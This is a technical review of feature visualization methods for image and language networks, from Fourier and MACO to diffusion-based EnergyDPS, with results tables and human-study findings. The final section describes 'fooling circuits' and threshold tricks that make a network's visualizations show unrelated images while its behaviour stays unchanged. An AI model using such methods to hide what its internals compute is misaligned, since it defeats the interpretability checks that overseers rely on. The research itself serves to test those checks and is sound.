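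A convenient way to do this is to describe the image by its waves. The Fourier transform converts an image into the strengths and positions of the waves that add up to it, and the inverse transform F⁻¹ converts them back. The researcher writes

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where w holds a scale for each wave, matched to its typical strength in photographs, and the search changes z. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but wave strengths are not, so this is called a decorrelated basis. Colours are also correlated with one another, and *Feature Visualization* measures and removes that correlation too.

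In the two-pattern example, the new coordinates are u and v, with c = u and f = 0.01v. The score c + 5f becomes u + 0.05v, and its gradient is (1, 0.05). One step of size 1 raises c by 1 and f by only 0.0005, whereas the same step in the original coordinates raises c by 1 and f by 5. The change of coordinates reduces the ratio of fine to coarse change by a factor of 10,000.

But every image is still reachable in the new coordinates. For example, setting v to 100 gives f = 1. The highest-scoring images are therefore the same, and only the direction of steepest ascent has changed. When the score has many peaks, the new direction can lead the search to a different one.

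*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the basis only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search has not converged and speed clearly matters. But the basis also seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other remedy is switched off.

The method stops working on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten such images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that no number of random transformations fixed it in the newer ones. This is unsurprising, because the Fourier basis can still produce noisy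 images.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues responded with a constraint that does exclude images. They call the method MACO, for magnitude constrained optimization. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and never changes it. The search changes only the phases:

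x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. The choice rests on psychological experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. In the two-pattern example, fixing the sizes at 1 and 0.01 leaves only the signs to choose, and the best available score is 1 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.05. The fine pattern can never contribute more than 0.05.

At each step, MACO also adds faint random noise to the image and enlarges a random crop that covers about a quarter of it on average.

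Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and a search on raw pixels, using ten random transformations in the latter two. They made 500 images for each of three networks, one per category. Plausibility is an image's distance from photographs of its category, measured in a network's internal layers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of images with a set of photographs. Lower plausibility and FID scores are better. The transfer score is the percentage of images to which another classifier gives the intended label, and the table shows the average over six classifiers.

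| Network | Measure | MACO | Fourier | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
| | FID | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| | Transfer | 81% | 40% | not given |
| ViT | Plausibility | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| | FID | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| | Transfer | 64% | 40% | not given |
| ResNet50V2 | Plausibility | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| | FID | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |
| | Transfer | 91% | 38% | not given |

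FlexiViT and ViT are vision transformers, and ResNet50V2 is a convolutional network. MACO has the best value in every comparison, but its lead varies widely. Its transfer scores are far higher, which suggests that its images contain features that several networks share. Its FID is only 2% better on ResNet50V2, and FID values in the hundreds mean that the images from all three methods are still far from photographs.

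It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the fixed magnitudes. In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's parts one at a time. The FID was 211 with the full method and 324.5 without the crops and the noise, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its transformations. MACO still had the better plausibility score, at 707 against 736. Fixing the magnitudes seems to work mainly in combination with the random crops.

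In the same test, the class score was 5.1 for the full method and 11.7 without crops and noise, so the more plausible images activated the network less.

Fel and colleagues overstate the effect of the constraint when they say it ensures that their images lie in the space of natural images. A picture with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds or smoke. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, fixing the magnitudes still leaves about 75,000 phases to choose, far more than the few dozen dimensions estimated for ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues also concede that an image may need to leave the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, such as a spurious feature.

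### Matching the features of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations throughout the network are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. To visualize a category, it uses random photographs from that category as references, and to visualize a neuron inside the network, it uses the image patches that activate the neuron most.

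The computer compares distributions by sorting. Suppose one channel has the activations 3, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted reference values are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The largest generated value, 5, gets the largest reference value, 4, as its target. The next largest, 3, gets 1, and the other two get 0. The squared differences are 1, 4, 1 and 0, so the loss is their average, 1.5. The search changes the image to reduce this loss over several layers.

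This discourages repetition directly, because copying a motif across the image gives a channel more high activations than real photographs do. Matching alone would also copy things that merely accompany the feature, such as the grass around an animal. For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the chosen neuron. They also keep small total variation and L2 penalties to clean up the result.

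They tested the images on CLIP, a network that had no part in making them. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The table shows how often CLIP picked the right category. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also matches feature statistics but does not work on vision transformers.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
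| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | not given | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | not given | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | not given | 56.0% | 65.8% |

VITAL's lead over MACO is very large, partly because VITAL has access to photographs of the category it must depict, while MACO uses only the average spectrum of all photographs. An image built to share the features of volcano photographs should be recognizable as a volcano, even if the network relies on only a few of those features. VITAL's pictures are not photorealistic. Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to paintings by Manet and acknowledge that every method they tested, including VITAL, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Sorting discards the position of each activation, so the loss does not directly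 control where the parts of an object go.

The two papers also disagree about how well MACO works. In the *VITAL* tests, ResNet50 assigned only 29% of MACO's images to the category they were made for, although the search had maximized that category's score. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for ResNet50V2. The papers used different versions of the network and different image sizes (224 pixels across in one, 512 in the other). A method's results seem to depend a good deal on who runs it and with which settings.

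### Realistic images from CLIP without a generator

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) searches for an image that matches a chosen text, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", according to CLIP. CLIP converts the image and the text into vectors of 512 numbers each, and the search maximizes the cosine similarity between them. On raw pixels, this search produces the usual noise.

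Fort and Whitaker write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single colour (1×1) up to full size (224×224). They enlarge every component to full size, add them up and squeeze the total into the permitted range of brightness. Each step updates all the components at once and averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. The search takes only 100 steps.

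A rough calculation shows why this favours coarse structure. If the gradient would brighten every pixel equally, the 1×1 component sums the gradients of all 50,176 pixels, so one step brightens the whole picture 50,176 times as much as the full-size component alone would. A stripe that repeats every two pixels cancels out within large blocks, so only components near full size can represent it. A wave that repeats k times across the image needs components of at least about 2k×2k, and their combined contributions give a boost roughly proportional to 1/k. If the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, the power of the resulting image falls as 1/k², as it does in photographs. Fort and Whitaker measured this spectrum in a generated image.

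The method produced recognizable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags without a trained generator. The researchers conclude that networks trained only to match or classify images contain generative knowledge. This is partly right, because a rule that favours coarse waves contains no information about what a volcano looks like, so the content must come from CLIP's weights.

The search stays near natural images because of the multi-resolution coordinates, the random shifts and noise, and perhaps the small number of steps. The decomposition doesn't exclude any image, since the full-size component could represent any image by itself. The noise that the raw-pixel search finds is therefore still available with a high score, and CLIP's score does not distinguish it from a photograph. When Fort and Whitaker kept the random transformations and the CLIP models but removed the multiple resolutions,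 the pictures lost their coherence. They also had to correct CLIP's score by hand, subtracting a fraction of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the search tended to write the requested words into the picture.

The prior therefore lies mostly in how the search moves, and a longer or differently designed search could move away from natural images. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the multiple resolutions prevent adversarial solutions. They show example pictures but no benchmark scores, and nearly all the pictures come from CLIP models, so their conclusion about discriminative networks in general goes beyond what they tested. They also found no obvious reason why some CLIP models were particularly poor generators.

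## Searching inside a generative model

Most hand-designed priors discourage unnatural images but leave them within reach. A trained generator allows a stricter method. The researcher takes a generator G, which turns a latent code z into an image, and searches over codes instead of pixels:

z* = argmax [ a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖² ]

Here a is again the activation of the chosen neuron, and ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the code. Every candidate is now an image that G can produce.

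At each step, the generator turns the code into an image, and the network under study processes that image. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, as in ordinary activation maximization, and then continues through the generator to give the gradient with respect to the code. Changing one number in the code usually changes many pixels together, so a step can recolour or reshape a whole object.

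The penalty is still needed when searching inside a generator. Suppose a generator takes a single number z as its code and always produces a coarse pattern of strength c = z and a fine pattern of strength f = 0.01z. The score c + 5f from the earlier example is then 1.05z. The generator fixes the ratio of the two patterns, so the search can no longer raise the fine pattern without raising the coarse one. But it can still raise z without limit, and at z = 100 the coarse pattern is 100 times its usual strength. The penalty prevents this by limiting z. With λ = 0.25, the best code is z = 2.1, which gives c = 2.1 and f = 0.021.

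### DGN-AM

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this search for feature visualization and named it DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. They used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to run a classifier backwards. The classifier, CaffeNet, is a close variant of AlexNet. Its sixth layer, fc6, describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers, and the generator learned to rebuild the photograph from them. The training had three goals:

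- The rebuilt image should match the original pixel by pixel.
- It should produce similar activations in CaffeNet's fifth layer.
- A second network, trained at the same time to tell rebuilt images from real ones, should fail to do so.

This training did not specify how the codes should be distributed, so there is no rule for drawing a random code, and the generator is not a full generative model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore constrained the codes by hand. They added a small penalty on the code's unsquared length (λ = 0.005) and clipped every entry to between 0 and three times its standard deviation on real photographs. Clipping improved the images substantially, which suggests that the generator makes poor images from codes unlike those of photographs.

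A CaffeNet image has 154,587 numbers, so searching over 4,096 numbers excludes nearly all of pixel space. But 4,096 is more than a hundred times the 25 to 40 dimensions estimated for ImageNet photographs, so the search could still produce many images unlike any photograph.

Generators that inverted CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, like the scattered pieces of bell pepper from earlier methods. Generators that inverted its fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole image, produced coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best pictures. The researchers suggest that the fragments repeat because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small patch, so the search has to adjust every patch separately, with nothing to determine whether the picture shows one robin or four.

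The resulting images had natural colours and looked more realistic than those of earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the training photographs nearest to these images, both in pixels and in eight layers of CaffeNet, and found no sign that the method was copying them. However, they judged quality by eye, and they chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that produced the best pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognizable it was.

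One generator could serve several networks, with varying success:

| Network under study | Result with the CaffeNet generator |
|---|---|
| CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet | best images |
| AlexNet, trained on 205 kinds of scene | realistic scenes, although the generator had trained only on ImageNet |
| A modified CaffeNet, trained on video frames of 101 human activities | recognizable but less sharp |
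| GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | worse, especially for ResNet-50 |

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are more accurate than CaffeNet, so their poorer pictures don't mean they had learned less. The generator may suit only networks similar to the one it inverts, or the gradient may degrade as it passes through a deeper network. Either way, the method can cause differences between two networks' pictures. DGN-AM also produced poor pictures of human and animal faces.

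The pictures could still reveal a network's errors. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM to make images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird. The survey also mentions two teams of neuroscientists who used these generators to make images that strongly activated neurons in living macaques.

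### Turning the search into a sampler

DGN-AM's images had little variety. For "cardoon", a plant related to the thistle, nearly all were close-ups of a single plant against a green background. The nine photographs that activated the neuron most looked similar, but cardoon photographs in general are much more diverse. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to recover that diversity by sampling from a probability distribution instead of searching for a single best image.

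By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a category y is proportional to two factors:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is the probability of the image under the natural-image distribution, and p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the category. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient has two parts:

∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x)

A standard method, Langevin sampling, uses such a gradient to draw samples. Each step moves the image slightly up the gradient and adds random noise of a matching size:

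x ← x + (σ²/2)∇log p(x | y) + N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) stands for noise drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². If the steps are small and numerous, the sampler visits images in proportion to their probability and doesn't settle on one peak. The exact version also rejects some steps, which requires computing p(x), so Nguyen and colleagues left the rejections out. They then gave each part its own size:

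x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(y | x) + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image toward realistic images of any kind, the ε₂ term moves it toward the target category, and the ε₃ term adds noise for variety.

The researchers found that three separate sizes worked better than one. But the update then no longer samples from p(x | y). Comparing it with the Langevin formula shows that, for small steps, it samples approximately from a distribution proportional to

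p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(y | x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²)

Raising ε₂ therefore gives the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

Nobody can calculate p(x) for photographs, but a denoising autoencoder can estimate its gradient. This is a network R that learns to restore data to which someone has added noise of variance σ². If the noise is small,

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The correction a good denoiser makes points toward more probable data. Suppose the data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best guess for the original of a noisy value x is x/1.01, because values far from 0 are rare and part of the distance is probably noise. For x = 2, the guess is 1.9802. Dividing the correction, 1.9802 − 2, by the noise variance gives −1.98, which is close to the true gradient of the data's log density, −2.

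### Earlier methods as special cases

Many earlier visualization methods use the same update without one or two of its terms. The settings in the table come from the Plug and Play paper by Nguyen and colleagues and from their survey.

| Method | Toward realistic images (ε₁) | Toward the target (ε₂) | Noise (ε₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained search | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 decay | λ, with a bell curve for each pixel | 1 | 0 |
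| Blur, total variation, jitter | a hand-designed change to the image | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | λ, with a bell curve for each code entry | 1 | 0 |
| Plug and Play, best version | 10⁻⁵, with a learned prior on codes | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

None of the earlier methods includes noise, which helps explain why their searches tend to converge on similar images.

The framework is also relevant to the choice between raw scores and probabilities. Its target term is the gradient of the log-probability, which avoids the vanishing gradient of the plain probability. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using this term in future work.

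### What Plug and Play networks produced

The researchers first applied the update to pixels, using a denoiser trained on images. The denoiser modelled photographs poorly, and the picture changed very slowly from step to step. They then searched over DGN-AM's fc6 codes instead and trained a separate denoiser on those codes, but the results looked much like DGN-AM's.

The existing generator and CaffeNet together form a better denoiser. The generator turns a code into an image, and CaffeNet turns that image back into a code, so any correction to the code has to pass through an image that the generator can produce. This version gave more varied and more realistic samples. The best images came from a generator trained without added noise, although the formula for the gradient assumes a denoiser trained with noise. The pair still returned sensible codes from heavily corrupted input.

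This best version probably does not work as a sampler. The usual 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding noise of size 10⁻¹⁷ to a code entry near 1 changes nothing. The target term's multiplier is also 100,000 times the realism term's, although the two gradients may differ in size. The procedure is closer to gradient ascent with a slight learned pull toward ordinary codes. Its success shows that this pull is useful, but Langevin sampling theory does not explain that success.

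Most of the evidence is visual. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten searches of 200 steps each, discarded every sample that the classifier gave a probability below 0.97, and displayed 400 of the rest. They report that increasing ε₁ pulled the samples toward generic images and away from the category. For a hidden neuron in AlexNet that responds to faces, the method produced human faces, dog faces and things that only vaguely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

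Replacing the classifier with a captioning network turned the system into a crude text-to-image generator. It could draw a red car or a blue one, but it did badly on people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training data. Some of its images were unrecognizable yet scored highly for the requested caption, so a search inside a generator can still produce fooling images. The researchers suspect that the captioning network was easy to fool, and that gradients from the 10 to 15 words of a caption may conflict.

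### Diffusion models and classifier guidance

A diffusion model provides the realism term at many levels of noise instead of one. To train it, the computer mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise n:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the photograph is at half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The network learns to estimate the noise, which is equivalent to estimating ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of noisy photographs at level t.

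Heavy noise spreads the training examples across the whole space of images, so the model gives a useful direction even from pure static, where generation starts. At each step, the model estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves the current image slightly toward that estimate and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. A denoiser trained at one low noise level has seen only nearly clean images, so its corrections are unreliable far from any photograph.

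Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process toward a chosen category. In classifier guidance, each denoising step follows the sum

∇log p_t(x) + s · ∇log p_t(y | x)

These are the realism and target terms of Plug and Play, and s is the guidance scale. The classifier's inputs are noisy images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on photographs with noise added.

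Raising the scale makes the images more typical of the category and less varied. Guidance with scale s is meant to sample approximately from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives the target category a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The sampler should produce the first image 1.5 times as often as the second at a scale of 1, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as often at a scale of 10, so unusual or ambiguous members of the category almost disappear.

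Dhariwal and Nichol saw this trade-off as they raised the scale. They also found that a scale of 1 was too weak for a diffusion model trained without category labels. The classifier gave the intended category a probability of about 50% on the finished images, but the images didn't look like that category. At a larger scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did match. The stronger classifier signal improved the images because the diffusion model's own term still limited what the sampler could produce.

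### Visualizing a network through text prompts

Feature visualization can also search the inputs of a text-to-image diffusion model. DiffExplainer (Pennisi et al., 2025) does this by optimizing the prompt, which the model receives as a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment. It keeps an opening such as "photo of" and adds a few vectors that need not correspond to any real word. It then changes the added vectors by gradient ascent, backpropagating through the whole diffusion process, to raise the activation that the generated images produce.

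*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing method, objects mainly that this approach can reach only the image distributions that some prompt describes. A prompt can name the category of an output neuron for "volcano", but a neuron deep inside the network may respond to a curve or texture that has no name. Zhou and colleagues also tried DEXTER, a related method that searches for prompts made of real words. On one internal feature, its best result reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods they tried reached about 15. This comparison covers only one feature, and Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER themselves.

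### EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS, which Zhou and colleagues released in May 2026, needs no prompt. It guides an image diffusion model directly, using the activation of an internal feature in place of the classifier's log-probability. It aims to sample from the base distribution reweighted by exp(β × activation), where β sets the strength of the guidance.

Zhou and colleagues draw samples because they consider a single best image misleading. For example, a standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions is densest at its centre, but a random draw almost always lies about 64 units away (the square root of 4,096). The probability of drawing a point within 32 units of the centre is below e⁻⁵⁷⁶. An optimizer that maximizes density would therefore return the centre, which a sampler practically never produces.

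The features come from DINOv3, a vision network from Meta that learned from images without category labels. Individual neurons in such a network often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder variant, which describes the activations at each position as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained it on a million ImageNet photographs and allowed 64 active features at each position. The score for a feature is 0.3 times its highest activation anywhere in the image plus 0.7 times its average positive activation. They report that this mixture suppresses repetitive textures better than the maximum alone.

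Each denoising step of EnergyDPS works as follows:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the current noisy one.
2. The computer takes the ordinary denoising step.
3. It measures the feature's score on the estimated clean image and computes the gradient of that score with respect to the noisy image.
4. It adds a multiple of this gradient to the image, unless the score is already above a set cap.

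The network under study receives only the estimated clean image, so the method does not need a version of that network trained on noisy images. But the sampling is approximate, because EnergyDPS uses a single estimate, while the exact correction would average exp(β × score) over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one. The paper's proof that guidance reaches the intended distribution covers only the exact correction.

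Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. The table shows the results for 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Raters, who didn't know which method had made the images, scored from 1 to 4 how clearly four images shared a concept. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

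| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS scores best in every quality and rating column, although its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The raters' written descriptions of the shared concept also agreed with one another slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

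The human ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Only four people took part, and one of them gave EnergyDPS an average of 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The other three preferred EnergyDPS by between 0.13 and 0.42 points. The individual scores in the paper's appendix also don't average to the published summary. Their averages are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which still ranks first.

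A clear concept may also be wrong, and the study could not check whether the raters' descriptions matched what activates each feature, because the features have no correct labels. The numerical comparison leaves out the four top photographs, so it does not test whether generated images explain a feature better than real ones do.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second term to the guidance that rewarded agreement with a text prompt, as measured by CLIP. Across the four images they produced, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The images differed greatly in content. Many natural-looking images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and an extra guidance term can influence which one is generated.

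These experiments don't show what happens under strong optimization, because the target activations were only ones that real photographs already reach, and the cap turned off the guidance above a set level. EnergyDPS is also slower and uses more memory than methods that optimize an image directly.

### Fluent dreaming

Text presents a different problem, because a prompt is a sequence of words or word fragments (tokens), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) addresses this with a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. "Dreaming" is another name for feature visualization.

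The method extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding prompts that make language models misbehave. The gradient indicates which token replacements would probably raise the activation most. The search tests many of these replacements and keeps those that raise it most. Used alone, it tends to produce gibberish, the textual equivalent of high-frequency noise.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization therefore also rewards fluency, which it measures with a language model's probabilities. It gives each prompt t a value

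a(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives it after the preceding text. This has the same form as the penalties for images, with the language model as the prior.

The method keeps several prompts at once, each with its own λ, to trace the frontier between activation and fluency. A prompt is on the frontier if no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating. Suppose prompt A has an activation of 10 and an average surprise of 8, and prompt B has 6 and 3. With λ = 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 4.5. With λ = 1, A scores 2 and B scores 3. Both are on the frontier. A prompt with an activation of 5 and a surprise of 4 is not, because B is more activating and more fluent.

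Thompson and colleagues applied the method to single neurons, to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and to arbitrary directions in its activations. They also compared the prompts with the dataset texts that most strongly activate the same parts. They think the method is most useful for studying how a model's parts respond to prompts slightly outside the normal range of text. A researcher can read along the frontier and see where the text stops making sense.

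This method can search every sequence of tokens, whereas DGN-AM searches only what its generator can produce. If λ is small enough, the highest-valued prompt can still be gibberish.

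## Whether a visualization shows the network or the prior

Searching inside a generator produces recognizable pictures but makes them harder to interpret. A detail may appear because it raises the neuron's activation, or because the generator usually produces it together with something that does. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two contributions, so their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every Fourier component instead of using a trained generator.

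### A stripe neuron and an animal generator

Suppose a neuron responds only to black and white stripes, and a researcher searches for its preferred image with a generator trained on photographs of animals. The search will probably return a zebra. Erasing the zebra's ears and the grass around it would not change the activation. The ears and grass appear because the generator learned from photographs in which such stripes came with a zebra's body, so changing the latent code to add stripes adds the body too.

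When the search uses a generator trained on natural images, a neuron that responds to stripes and one that responds only to whole zebras would both lead to much the same picture of a zebra, and the researcher could not tell the two neurons apart by looking. Without a generator, the search could return plain stripes for the stripe neuron. But real neurons also respond strongly to fine noise, and an unrestrained search would mostly find that. The noise does activate the neuron most, but people learn almost nothing from it.

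Zhou and colleagues put this trade-off in mathematical form. They call a set of visualizations faithful if its average activation reaches a chosen level, and interpretable if its distribution q stays close to the natural-image distribution p. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The closest distribution that reaches the required activation is

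q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · a(x)) / Z

where β grows with the required level and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting, the one that EnergyDPS aims for, is called exponential tilting. In practice, a generative model has to stand in for p.

Suppose 1% of the animal generator's images are zebras, which give the stripe neuron an activation of 10. One image in a million is a close-up of striped hide, which gives an activation of 12, and all the others give 0. With β = 1, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 for zebras, 10⁻⁶ × e¹² ≈ 0.16 for close-ups of hide and 0.99 for everything else. About 99.5% of the samples would show a zebra and about one in 1,400 would show a close-up of hide, although the close-up activates the neuron more.

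The formula also separates the network's contribution from the generator's. Two images with the same activation get the same factor exp(βa), so their relative frequency is the same among the visualizations as in the generator's output. The network affects only how often each activation level occurs. Differences between images with the same activation, such as whether the stripes are on a zebra or a shirt, come from the generator.

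Hand-designed penalties and random transformations can impose a prior of their own, although Fel and colleagues regard them as faithful because they depend only on the network under study. Total variation, for example, penalizes narrow stripes much more than a single sharp edge. A search with a strong penalty may therefore return broad stripes even if the neuron responds more to narrow ones, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect this from the image.

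### What people can predict from the pictures

If a visualization shows what a neuron responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the neuron's response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten participants and the channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). For each channel, a participant saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

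Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

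Experts did no better than lay people. Results were only slightly better for channels chosen for their clear visualizations, and the difference was not statistically significant, so unusually obscure channels do not explain the poor result.

The test may favour photographs, because the images participants judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a network mainly concern its behaviour on natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting such behaviour, but it has little bearing on whether synthetic images can reveal responses that no available photograph would trigger.

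Supporters of synthetic images also claim that the images isolate what causes an activation, such as a dog's eye rather than the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different place. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more.

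The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 for each of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no reference images at all

Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. A rule that ignores the references and picks the copy whose square hides the less varied patch reached 63%.

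The synthetic images therefore added about seven points to what people could guess from the photograph alone, and they did no better than photographs on the task designed to reveal such an advantage. However, the square is too large to isolate small features. It covers about 16% of a 224-pixel image, so a square that hides a dog's eye will usually hide other parts of its face too.

Fel and colleagues repeated the covering task in September 2023 with 174 people and output neurons from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw images from the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization*, and the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no images. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. No group saw photographs, so the study did not test whether MACO's images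 help more than the photographs that had outperformed the older synthetic images in 2020.

| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 50 people per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

### Altering the picture without altering the behaviour

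Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified networks so that their visualizations showed unrelated images while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. One method adds a small group of neurons that they call a fooling circuit. Take GoogLeNet's "feather" neuron F and its "donut" neuron D. The researchers trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualization search, and then combined the three:

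B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, and A replaces F as the network's "feather" output. With k = 100, a photograph of a feather with F = 20 and D = 2 has E = 1, so B = 0, C = 20 and A = 20, which matches the original neuron's output. During a visualization search, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D, and gradient ascent on the "feather" output produces an image of a donut.

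The classifier correctly labeled 99.49% of held-out test images. Its task is easy because the search starts from noise and ends in an obviously synthetic picture. When every neuron in the last layer had a fooling circuit, each category's visualization showed a different category, but the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could also replace D with a fixed filter containing any picture they chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

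Their other method needs no classifier. It works because a search usually reaches much higher activations than any photograph does. The researchers added a term to each channel in one layer of ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that it stayed at zero for photographs. The term's filter combined the channel's original filter with a strong pattern at right angles to it. When a search raised the activation beyond the natural range, the term switched on and the added pattern determined the picture. All 512 channels in the layer then gave nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

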